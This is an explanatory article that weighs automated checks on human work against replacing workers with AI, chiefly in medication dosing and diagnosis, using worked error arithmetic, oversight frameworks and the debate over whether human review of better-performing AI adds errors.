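# Automated checks on human work compared with full replacement in AI deployment

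## What automated checks and replacement are, and how to compare them

An automated check is a machine that examines work a person has done or is about to do, and warns or stops that person when it finds a likely error. In replacement, the machine does the task without a person doing it first. Organisations that introduce artificial intelligence (AI) into work that can hurt people often have to choose between the two. The choice affects how much harm occurs and how much control people keep over the machine, and an arrangement that does well on one can do badly on the other.

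An automated check can be simple or sophisticated, and the same few quantities describe both kinds. Nurses have worked for more than two decades with barcode scanners that do little more than match one code against another. Clinics in Nairobi now use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read a clinician's notes during the visit and flag a doubtful diagnosis.

### One dose, four arrangements

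Giving a drug to a hospital patient is a useful first example because hospitals have tried several ways of splitting the task between people and machines.

On many wards, software checks the doses that nurses give. In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software compares both with the order on file. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines such systems at five American hospitals and says the software should confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. According to the paper, hospitals wanted the systems because errors at the bedside make up 26% to 32% of medication errors in adult patients, and staff intercept them far less often than errors at any earlier stage.

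*Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* (Boughton, Bally and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that gives insulin without anyone approving the individual doses. At hospitals in Cambridge and Bern, a sensor under the skin measured each patient's glucose, an algorithm on a tablet computer recalculated the infusion rate every 12 minutes, and a pump delivered the insulin. Fixed rules capped the infusion and suspended it when glucose reached 4.2 mmol/L or fell quickly, and the pump returned to a preset rate after 30 minutes without sensor data. The 21 patients on the system spent 68.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 36.4% for 22 patients on their ward's usual insulin treatment. The difference was large, but the trial was small and its main outcome was glucose, not complications or deaths. As of 2024, regulators had approved automated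 insulin systems only for use outside hospital, according to the review *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults*.

In a third arrangement, the machine does the work and a person reviews it. *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* (Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of one such program, GlucoTab, on a diabetes ward in Graz. GlucoTab proposes insulin doses based on each patient's recent blood tests. A doctor confirms the total daily dose once a day. Nurses see a suggestion after every test, may overrule it, and give the injection themselves. They accepted 99.5% of the suggestions for long-acting insulin and about 85% of those for mealtime insulin. The study had 30 patients and no comparison group, and two of its authors work for the vendor.

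In the last arrangement, the machine handles some cases alone and people handle the rest. A children's hospital in Shanghai reviews prescriptions this way, though doctors still write every one. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system*, describe software that sorts orders by the harm they could do. It passes the mild cases with an on-screen reminder to the doctor, sends the severe ones to a pharmacist for approval, and blocks the life-threatening ones until the doctor changes the order. The share sent to pharmacists has settled at around 3.7% of prescriptions. A ward could divide insulin treatment in a similar way, with the pump treating steady patients and nurses treating unstable ones.

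### Alerts, hard stops and designs that rule the error out

Checks differ in how much they leave to the person. An advisory alert, or soft stop, warns the user but lets them carry on. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, the user usually only has to acknowledge it. An infusion pump's warning about an unusually high rate is one example. A hard stop blocks the action until someone resolves the problem. Some hospitals set their records software to prevent anyone from changing the route of vincristine, a cancer drug, from intravenous to anything else, because injecting it into the spinal fluid is usually fatal. Other hard stops let the user proceed after a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist. The middle tier in Shanghai is one of these.

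Mistake-proofing goes further by designing the process so that an error either cannot happen or is immediately obvious. Syringes for feeding tubes and for spinal injections now have connectors that do not fit an intravenous line, so a nurse who picks up the wrong syringe cannot attach it. *Chapter 1. What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a guide from the US government's health research agency, traces the idea to the engineer Shigeo Shingo, who formalised it for Toyota's production system under the Japanese name poka-yoke.

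The syringe and vincristine examples both come from ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, a 2026 guide from an American patient-safety organisation. It ranks safety measures roughly by how little they depend on human attention. Designs that force the right action are at the top, alerts and checklists are in the middle, and appeals to be more careful are at the bottom. The ranking is based on principles of human-factors engineering, and the guide gives no measured effects for the levels. It also places barcode scanning in the top group, which is generous because a check that nurses can override is advisory, even if hospital policy requires it. Nurses in the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted.

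When a hard stop fires wrongly, the user cannot proceed. The 2025 review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a nearly hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment. Designers therefore tend to reserve hard stops for actions that are almost never right.

### How many errors a check removes

A check prevents an error only if the work passes through the check, the check flags the error, and the person acts on the flag. Coverage is the share of the work that passes through the check. Detection is the share of errors in that work that the check flags. Heeding is the share of correct flags that lead the person to fix the error.

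Software that gives good advice can still fail if it covers too few cases or people don't heed it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of AI Consult, the language-model tool in the Nairobi clinics. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. An audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, and reviewers rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often didn't follow correct advice. The clinics rebuilt it to run in the background of every visit.

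Each share applies to what the previous step let through, so the shares multiply:

interception rate = coverage × detection × heeding

Suppose 500 of 10,000 doses contain an error. If nurses scan 80% of doses, and errors are as common among scanned doses as among the rest, 400 of the errors are in scanned doses. If the check detects 90% of those errors, it flags 360. If nurses heed 70% of the flags, they correct 252 errors. The interception rate is then 50.4%, and 248 doses, or 2.48% of the total, still contain an error.

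These figures are invented but plausible. The systematic review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (2013) found a median error rate of 10.5% in its largest group of studies, excluding timing errors. *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors*, a 2022 before-and-after study, found that the rate of non-timing errors fell from 4.77% to 2.55%, although the fall was not statistically significant after adjustment.

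Of the 248 errors, 100 come from skipped scans, 40 from missed detections, and 108 from ignored alerts. Spending money on a better algorithm would address the smallest of the hospital's problems. Even a perfect detector would save only 28 more patients from an error, because nurses would still skip a fifth of the scans and ignore three in ten alerts. Completing every scan would instead save 63 more, and heeding every alert would save 108 more.

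The result also depends on the assumption about scanned and unscanned doses. Nurses skip scans for reasons such as a missing wristband or a smudged label, and mistakes may be most likely then. If the unscanned fifth of doses accounted for 200 of the 500 errors, the check would catch 189 and leave 311.

The same arithmetic sets the bar for replacement. Counting errors alone, a machine that gives all 10,000 doses does better than the checked nurses only if it errs on fewer than 2.48% of them. In general:

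replacement wins if machine error rate < human error rate × (1 − interception rate)

To improve on nurses with no check, the machine would only have to err on fewer than 5% of doses. A machine that errs on 3% would therefore be better than unchecked nurses but worse than checked ones, and a trial that compares a machine with ordinary practice can miss this. Boughton and colleagues compared their pump with whatever treatment each ward normally gave. Their result is good evidence of how the pump compares with that treatment, but it doesn't show how the pump would compare with nurses using dosing software.

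The same formula applies when people review a machine's work. If a machine errs on 4% of doses and reviewers catch and correct half of those errors, 2% of doses are still wrong. That is a lower error rate than the checked nurses have, though the machine alone would not beat them.

Dividing the cases between nurses and a machine can reduce errors even if the machine is too weak to handle every case. Suppose that 150 of the 248 surviving errors fall among the 3,000 hardest doses and 98 among the other 7,000. A machine that errs on 1% of the easier doses would make 70 errors there instead of 98, and the total would drop to 220. This assumes that nurses do no worse when they see only hard cases.

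Counting errors this way treats a tenfold overdose noticed late the same as a slightly low dose of a vitamin, so a machine that makes fewer errors could still do more harm if its errors were worse. It also omits errors that the check itself causes, such as a delayed treatment, or a mistake missed by a nurse who stopped reading labels because the scanner is supposed to catch them.

An automated check helps to the extent that it and the person it checks make mistakes on different cases. Errors they share are harder to see. A barcode system compares the drug with the order. If the doctor ordered the wrong dose, neither the nurse nor the scanner will catch it, and a detection rate that the vendor measured on mismatched barcodes will not reflect such misses. A dosing machine that read the same order would also give the wrong dose.

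### Why rare errors make for poor alerts

Detection measures how well a check catches errors. The person at the bedside instead experiences the check's alert precision, which is the share of alerts that point to a real error. Precision can be low even when detection is high, because correct doses vastly outnumber wrong ones and each correct dose can trigger a false alarm.

Suppose a check screens 10,000 doses, 200 of which contain an error. If it flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the 9,800 correct doses, nurses see 180 real alerts and 490 false ones, so 27% of the 670 alerts are real. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1% and the check still flags 90% of the errors, there are only 98 false alerts, and 65% of the 278 alerts are real.

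| Errors in 10,000 doses | Real alerts | Share real, 5% false alarms | Share real, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 49% | 83% |
| 200 | 180 | 27% | 65% |
| 100 | 90 | 15% | 48% |

As the table shows, when staff make fewer errors, a larger share of alerts are false. If a ward halves its own error rate from 200 to 100 and keeps the same software, 85% of its alerts will be false. Nurses will then have some reason to ignore them, so the rate at which they heed alerts, which the worked example held at 70%, may fall as precision does. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

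Designers can raise the threshold for an alert, which usually means missing more errors, or they can make alerts more disruptive when the stakes are higher. The current version of AI Consult takes the second approach. As Korom and colleagues describe it, a green mark means no concern, a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the clinician may open or ignore, and a red pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, appears only where harm is probable or severe. In early testing, red alerts fired too often over gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but the clinics loosened the standard and accepted catching fewer minor faults to keep the serious alerts credible.

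### Safety and oversight

Everything so far concerns safety, meaning the harm that reaches people. Oversight is a separate criterion. It means that people can notice when the system is going wrong, stop it and correct it, and that someone can answer for what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes the required abilities, which include watching for anomalies, interpreting the system's outputs, resisting over-reliance on them, and intervening to override or reverse them.

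In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. That is a sensible test of whether oversight is useful, but a low count of past harms is weak evidence that staff could take over when a sensor drifts or a software update changes the dosing. Gaube and colleagues also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

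There is fairly broad agreement on what an overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements from earlier work. An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, enough knowledge of the system and the situation to judge when to do so. An overseer also needs self-control and fitting intentions, because someone who is exhausted, or who mainly wants to clear the queue, will fail even with a working stop button.

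A person can sign off on every decision without providing effective oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom the process produces no decision, from a person who acts as a switch, able to step in while the process otherwise runs by itself. The doctor who confirms GlucoTab's daily dose is a gate, while ward staff around the closed-loop pump are closer to switches. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it oversees nothing, and that someone acting as a switch may protect patients better if they are prepared and have a real chance to intervene. They add that effective oversight needs judgement at least partly independent of the machine, and that long reliance on the machine's assessments can weaken that independence.

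The four ways of giving a drug therefore raise different questions about oversight. A nurse with a barcode scanner still does the job, and can carry on by hand if the scanner breaks. The pump adjusts itself 120 times a day, too often for anyone to approve each change, so control depends on alarms, safety limits and the finger-prick tests that nurses still do. In Shanghai, pharmacists write the rules that pass mild cases without individual approval, and two senior pharmacists must approve each drug's entry.

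GlucoTab's results are the hardest to interpret. Nurses accepted 99.5% of the long-acting doses it suggested, but they may have done so because the suggestions were excellent or because they had stopped checking them. The mealtime doses are more informative. Aberer and colleagues recorded 67 corrections to them, typically small reductions, which suggests that at least some of the staff were still checking the suggested dose against the patient's condition.

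## The case for keeping people at work and checking them

The cautious way to bring a machine into dangerous work is to leave the job with the people who already do it and use the machine to catch their mistakes. Five premises support this. People and machines tend to err on different cases, so the two together catch more mistakes than either alone. A machine that can only warn or stop the work can do less harm than one that does the job itself. If the check breaks down, the work returns to its earlier standard. People keep their skills and remain answerable for the result. An organisation can introduce a check cheaply, and withdraw it just as cheaply if it works poorly.

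None of these premises requires the machine to be worse than the person. Someone who accepts them could agree that software spots dosing errors better than any nurse and still want the nurse to give the dose.

### Who holds the position

Doctors' organisations are the most prominent defenders of this approach. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology assists people. In June 2026 it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, on the grounds that patients deserve accountability and a physician who understands their individual needs. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates would accept autonomous tools only if the treating physician directs their use and auditable data show that they are safe and effective.

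The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, says that AI should complement clinicians' decisions, not replace them. In setting out the college's reasons, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) concede in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians, but argue that incomplete or flawed inputs can produce flawed outputs that mislead doctors into dangerous decisions. The college's 2026 ethics paper would allow autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and always with a clinician able to step in, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026).

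Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, holds a more conditional view. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, his critics Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) summarise his book *A Giant Leap* as arguing that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". In KFF's *AI* (2026), a podcast interview, Wachter says that an expert doctor knows which follow-up questions to ask, and can accept two of an AI's suggested diagnoses while dismissing a third as crazy.

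Yet Wachter wants researchers to test whether keeping a human involved helps. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he suggests that a person in the loop may make the results worse, and asks why a patient should need a doctor to prescribe blood pressure medication if an AI can diagnose the condition. He also co-wrote a proposal to license autonomous clinical AI. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, reports that under this proposal a system would have to pass medical exams and a supervised trial period before receiving a limited licence. He therefore defends the human doctor mainly in cases of complex or frightening illness.

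Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in his 2020 article *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers should aim for high levels of both human control and automation. He treats the two as separate dimensions, whereas engineers have often pictured a single scale on which the person loses whatever control the machine gains. One of his examples is the morphine pump that a hospital patient operates with a button. The patient decides when to request another dose, and the pump enforces a minimum interval so that repeated presses cannot cause an overdose. Shneiderman also wants systems to keep records, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators can establish what went wrong and who was responsible.

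Some of these positions also allow arrangements other than automated checks. A program such as GlucoTab, which proposes insulin doses for staff to approve, could satisfy both the AMA and the ACP because a doctor still decides. But staff see the program's dose first and never have to work out their own, which weakens several of the five premises.

### Two layers and the errors they share

A worker and an automated check catch fewer errors together than their separate error rates suggest if both fail on the same cases, as a nurse and a barcode scanner do when the doctor's order is wrong. Suppose that people err on 500 of 10,000 cases, that the check misses 10% of errors, and that people heed every alert. If the misses are random, 50 errors remain. But if 100 of the 500 errors come from a wrong entry in the patient's record, and the check relies on the same record, it flags none of those 100.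 It still misses 10% of the other 400, so 140 errors remain, nearly three times as many.

Clinicians sometimes have information that the record lacks. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, recalls patients whose scans and scores showed no change, but she sensed that something was wrong. She acted on that instinct and believes the outcome would have been worse if she had followed the data. Her account is a good illustration of why a person at the bedside adds information beyond the data, but it is weak evidence of how much they add, because she doesn't count the times such an instinct was wrong.

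For the same reason, a check is weaker if it reads only what the person wrote down. The language model in the Nairobi clinics can flag gaps in a history, but it cannot detect that a clinician misheard a symptom. A barcode scanner is more independent because it reads the wristband instead of relying on the nurse to identify the patient.

The order of work also affects independence. Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025), in *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can't Replace Your Doctor*, describe a test at Duke University of an AI tool that looks for swelling and small bleeds in the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. The tool helped expert radiologists find more of them, but it also flagged harmless blurs as dangerous. The Duke team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully before consulting the tool. Radiologists who do this can compare their own view with the tool's answer.

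So the first premise holds when the check has its own source of information and the person commits to a judgement before seeing the machine's. If either condition fails, multiplying the two error rates makes the arrangement look safer than it is.

### How much harm a check can do

Suppose dosing software gets 100 of 10,000 doses wrong. If it controls the pump, 100 patients get a wrong dose. If it only checks doses that nurses have already prepared correctly, its errors are 100 false alarms, and if nurses follow one in ten of them, 10 patients get a wrong dose. Nurses can stop the software's errors from reaching patients, but they stop fewer the more readily they defer to it.

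Wachter makes a similar argument in an essay excerpted in Up@dawn 2.0's *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026). He wants close vetting of AI that acts without supervision, and of AI inside insulin pumps and surgical robots, where a mistake can be catastrophic and a doctor has little chance to catch it.

Hard stops can delay correct treatment, and a check that can take over the controls is even more dangerous. Toyota Research Institute has worked on such a check, called Guardian. In the institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Gill Pratt distinguishes Guardian from Chauffeur, which drives the car throughout an autonomous trip. Guardian leaves the driver in control and engages only when it anticipates a crash, first with lights and alarms and then, if necessary, by changing the car's speed or steering.

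Pratt says that the two systems share basically the same software for perceiving the road and planning a path, so Guardian is no better at interpreting traffic. Its advantage is that it acts for only a few moments, and an attentive driver may still see a danger it misses. However, it can brake or swerve when it detects a danger that isn't there.

By 2019 the division of control between driver and machine had become less distinct. Toyota Research Institute (2019) described "blended envelope control" for its Guardian system, modelled on fighter jets, in which the pilot uses the stick to indicate an intention and the flight computer translates it into movements that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Toyota's engineers reconstructed a three-car crash on a California motorway and concluded that Guardian's best response would have been to accelerate out of the way. They rehearsed this on a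 test track with a soft dummy vehicle and showed that the manoeuvre could work in that situation. But because they chose the situation for its crash, the test could not show how often Guardian would accelerate when it shouldn't.

Boeing's MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, shows the danger of software that intervenes in a person's work. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. Like Guardian, it stepped in when it detected danger while a pilot was flying by hand, though it wasn't designed to catch pilots' mistakes in general. If the nose appeared too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the nose's angle. A pilot could counter it with a switch, but it could start again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out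 of the crews' flight manual.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 led MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the plane's nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight suggests that a false warning is less dangerous than a false intervention. The same sensor fault set off both MCAS and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. That crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, which disabled MCAS, and flew safely to Jakarta with the column still shaking. False warnings can still cause problems, and Indonesia's investigators found that the many alerts on Flight 610 added to its crew's workload.

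Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time it detects a high angle, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up. Those changes suggest a more careful version of the second premise. A check has less power to do harm if designers limit what it can do and the person knows how to overrule it, not merely because a person remains at the controls.

### When the check stops working

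If a nurse's scanner breaks, the nurse can carry on by hand, but a ward where a machine gives every dose needs someone who can take over at once. This is an advantage of checks, but the argument for them also depends on the nurse still reading labels as carefully as before the scanner arrived.

Suppose nurses make errors on 5% of doses when no scanner checks their work. With a scanner, they relax and make errors on 7%, but the scanner catches half of those, so 3.5% of doses are wrong. When the scanner fails, all 7% go through, which is worse than having no scanner. If it failed half the time, the average would be 5.25%, also worse than having none, though real systems are usually more reliable than that. Silent failures are the greater worry, because nurses who don't know the scanner is down have no reason to take extra care.

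Pratt's 2017 speech gives a reason to expect people to stay more alert doing the work than supervising a machine. He cites an experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a clock hand that occasionally jumped two seconds instead of one, and the longer they watched, the more of these double jumps they missed. A driver supervising a nearly self-driving car has a similar task. Pratt feared that the less often such a car handed back control, the more its driver would trust it. At 65 miles per hour, the car would have to spot trouble about 1,500 feet ahead to give a distracted driver 15 seconds' notice. Guardian avoids this handover because the driver is already driving.

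In medicine, AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when an AI model rarely errs. The commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) treats human vigilance as an unreliable safeguard.

Doing the work themselves doesn't fully protect people from relying on the machine. Doraiswamy and Benioff cite a European study of doctors who used AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. The doctors carried out the procedure themselves throughout, but when they later worked without AI, they found fewer precancerous polyps than they had before they ever used it. Experience may not help much either. Daneshvar and colleagues report that experts over-rely on automated systems as readily as beginners do, and that training makes little difference.

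A ward can look for this without switching off the check. If the check records each error it flags, a rising number of flagged errors per thousand doses suggests staff may be relying on it, provided the patients and the software haven't changed.

### Skill and responsibility

Working keeps a skill in use, but medical educators also worry about people who never acquire the skill. Wachter calls this "never skilling" in the KFF interview, and says it is why he would keep diagnosis in the curriculum even though AI can now suggest diagnoses. Without that training, he says, doctors would become laypeople again, unable to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The ACP, in its 2026 paper, treats the loss of skill as an ethical matter because patients are harmed when a system makes an error that the doctor can no longer catch.

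The college also argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, as Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and a court or licensing board can penalise the doctor for a bad one. That gives the doctor a reason to take care, as long as the doctor could have acted differently. Wachter recounts that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, asked whether it is fair to hold a doctor liable for an AI's error after the AI has been right 20 times in a row. Her challenge is most serious for doctors who approve a machine's decisions. It is more reasonable to blame someone who made the decision and received a warning about it, unless most of the warnings were false.

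Doctors also have an interest in the answer. Wachter predicts that if they feel their jobs are under threat, some will frame their objections as concerns about patient safety. That doesn't make the AMA's argument wrong, but some of its public case rests on intuition. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. Most people probably wouldn't today, but their preference doesn't show which treatment is safer. Wachter suspects that it would weaken if seeing a human added $5,000 a year to the cost of insurance.

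### The cost of starting and stopping

An automated check leaves existing jobs in place, so a hospital can try one on a single ward and turn it off if it performs badly. Replacement is harder to undo. Wachter says in Smith's *AI and Healthcare* that UCSF used to employ about a hundred people to write notes during doctors' appointments, and that AI has now replaced them all. He regards this as a success, but if the software proved unsafe, the hospital would have to hire and train new note-takers or have its doctors type the notes.

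Checks can also spread sooner than full replacement. Pratt argued in 2017 that highly automated cars would take decades to make up a significant share of American traffic, but that features such as automatic emergency braking, which he called an early form of Guardian, could go into ordinary cars straight away. By 2019 Toyota had made automatic braking standard on nearly every model it sold in the United States. Driverless taxis have since become routine in San Francisco, but most people still drive themselves, so his argument still holds.

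Introducing an automated check is more disruptive than it looks when the software changes how everyone works. Wachter had expected electronic health records to make care safer and more efficient. They did to some extent, but they also left doctors typing instead of looking at their patients, and answering a hundred messages after a day in clinic. Removing a check is also more disruptive than it looks if staff have come to depend on it.

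The larger expense is labour. A hospital that checks its nurses pays for both the nurses and the software, and if the checks interrupt them, the nurses may see fewer patients. Alon Bergman, who wrote the licensing proposal with Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, told Penn LDI that helping existing clinicians do more cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians limits the gain. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), Wachter points out that many patients without good insurance already can't get a primary care appointment. Automated checks don't help these patients, because there is no doctor's work to check.

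## The case for replacing people once the machine is better

If a machine does a medical job better than the people who now do it, leaving the job with them exposes patients to errors the machine would not make. An automated check catches some of those errors, but supporters of replacement would rather prevent them by giving the machine the work. They also doubt that a person can improve the better machine's results by reviewing them.

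*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, makes this case for medicine. Its lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a University of Pennsylvania bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy. He wrote it with his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal. It is an opinion piece, though the authors reviewed research on AI in medicine published since January 2024.

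Three of the four have commercial interests in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father has invested in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. These interests are a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

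### The argument in the JAMA essay

The authors limit their claim to cognitive work, which excludes surgery and other physical procedures. They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks. The table shows some of the results they cite, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

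| Task | Test | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 159 simulated consultations | 97% rated favourably for drawing out the complaint | 50% |
| Diagnosis | 377 complex cases, of which doctors saw 302 | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases | $2,396 per case, with about four times as many correct diagnoses | $2,963 per case |
| Choosing treatment | The same simulated consultations | Appropriate in 90% | 37% |
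| Managing chronic disease | Insulin adjustment in type 2 diabetes | Best dose reached in a median of 15 days | More than 56 days |

The gaps are large, but some of the comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the test-ordering study, the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do with a difficult case. Only the insulin study was a trial in which the AI helped treat real patients.

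The authors claim that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who steps in to correct it will probably make the results worse. They base this on meta-analyses of experiments in which people and AI worked together. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose practice. They therefore argue that medicine is approaching a point after which AI alone will give better care than doctors, with or without AI. They predict that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

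If the essay is right, a rule that a doctor must approve every decision would eventually harm patients. The Medical Republic summarises it as a call for regulators to stop insisting on a human in the loop. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a Khosla Ventures follow-up by some of the same authors, is milder. It accepts that doctors with AI tools may provide good care, and proposes experiments that put AI in control.

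Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without human supervision of each case. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions, which failed. Under the model bill, a company would receive a full licence once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Because that standard leaves out automated checks, an AI could meet it and still make more errors than a doctor whose work a machine checks.

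### How correcting a better machine can add errors

In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who changes its answer is more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix one.

Suppose a machine chooses 10,000 doses and gets 400 wrong. Reviewers fix half of those errors, but they also change 1% of the 9,600 correct doses to wrong ones. That leaves 200 old errors and 96 new ones, or 296 in total, so the review is worthwhile. Now suppose a better machine gets only 10 doses wrong and the reviewers behave as before. They fix 5 errors and add about 100, so patients receive roughly ten times as many wrong doses as they would without the review.

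In general:

review helps if machine error rate × share of errors fixed > (1 − machine error rate) × share of correct answers spoiled

Reviewers who fix half of the better machine's errors do more good than harm only if they spoil fewer than one in 2,000 of its correct doses. They could stay below that rate by intervening less often as the machine improved. The essay argues that they probably would not, citing research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

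Other research finds the opposite fault, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A reviewer who approves everything wastes time and fixes no errors, but adds none. The essay's prediction that review will make care worse therefore depends on doctors intervening too much.

A hospital might still accept a hundred slightly wrong doses to prevent one fatal overdose, but it could get much of that benefit with fewer wrong doses by asking reviewers to check only doses that could kill.

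### Formulas and clinicians since 1954

Psychologists argued about whether experts should overrule a formula long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, of the University of Minnesota, published a book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person: clinical prediction, in which an expert judges the facts, and statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable comparisons, covering outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

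Later research supported him. Grove and Meehl examined 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. Grove and other colleagues published a full meta-analysis of these studies in 2000. Pollock writes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that at most 5% of them favoured the expert's informal judgement. Many of the results were ties, however, which favour the formula only because it is cheaper.

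Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, if a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But in a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many exceptions, and that their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. They thought that clinicians might do better than the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but had little research to support this.

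This is close to the essay's argument about doctors and AI, and it has faced a similar objection. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, points out that the studies tested single decisions in a laboratory, and that attempts to bring the formulas into clinics have generally failed. Meehl's comparisons also used facts that someone had already collected. They are strong evidence that a formula combines facts at least as well as an expert, but little evidence about whether a machine could get those facts from a frightened or confused patient.

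### Where no skilled worker is available

Meehl and the JAMA paper compare machines with experts, but many people have no expert to turn to. For them the alternative to a machine may be no service at all, so even a machine that is worse than a specialist could help.

Medicine@Brown's *Doc in the Machine* describes how Google worked with Aravind Eye Hospital in Madurai, India, on software to screen retinal scans for diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can prevent the disease from causing blindness if they find and treat it early, but most of the millions of Indians at risk live far from an ophthalmologist.

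Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs treatment. Specialists would detect 95% of the cases they saw, but they can see only 2,000 people. If the disease is equally common among those they see, they find 95 cases. Software that detects only 85% of cases but screens all 10,000 people finds 425. It also produces more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 people who don't need treatment, 950 people may make a long journey for nothing. The 425 patients benefit only if someone can treat them, so the work is divided between software that screens and doctors who treat.

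Requiring a person to review every result could remove most of this advantage. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed clinicians have little room for careful oversight, and that the rush is worst in poorly funded settings. So the places that would gain most from a machine are often the least able to supervise it, and may be slow to notice when it goes wrong.

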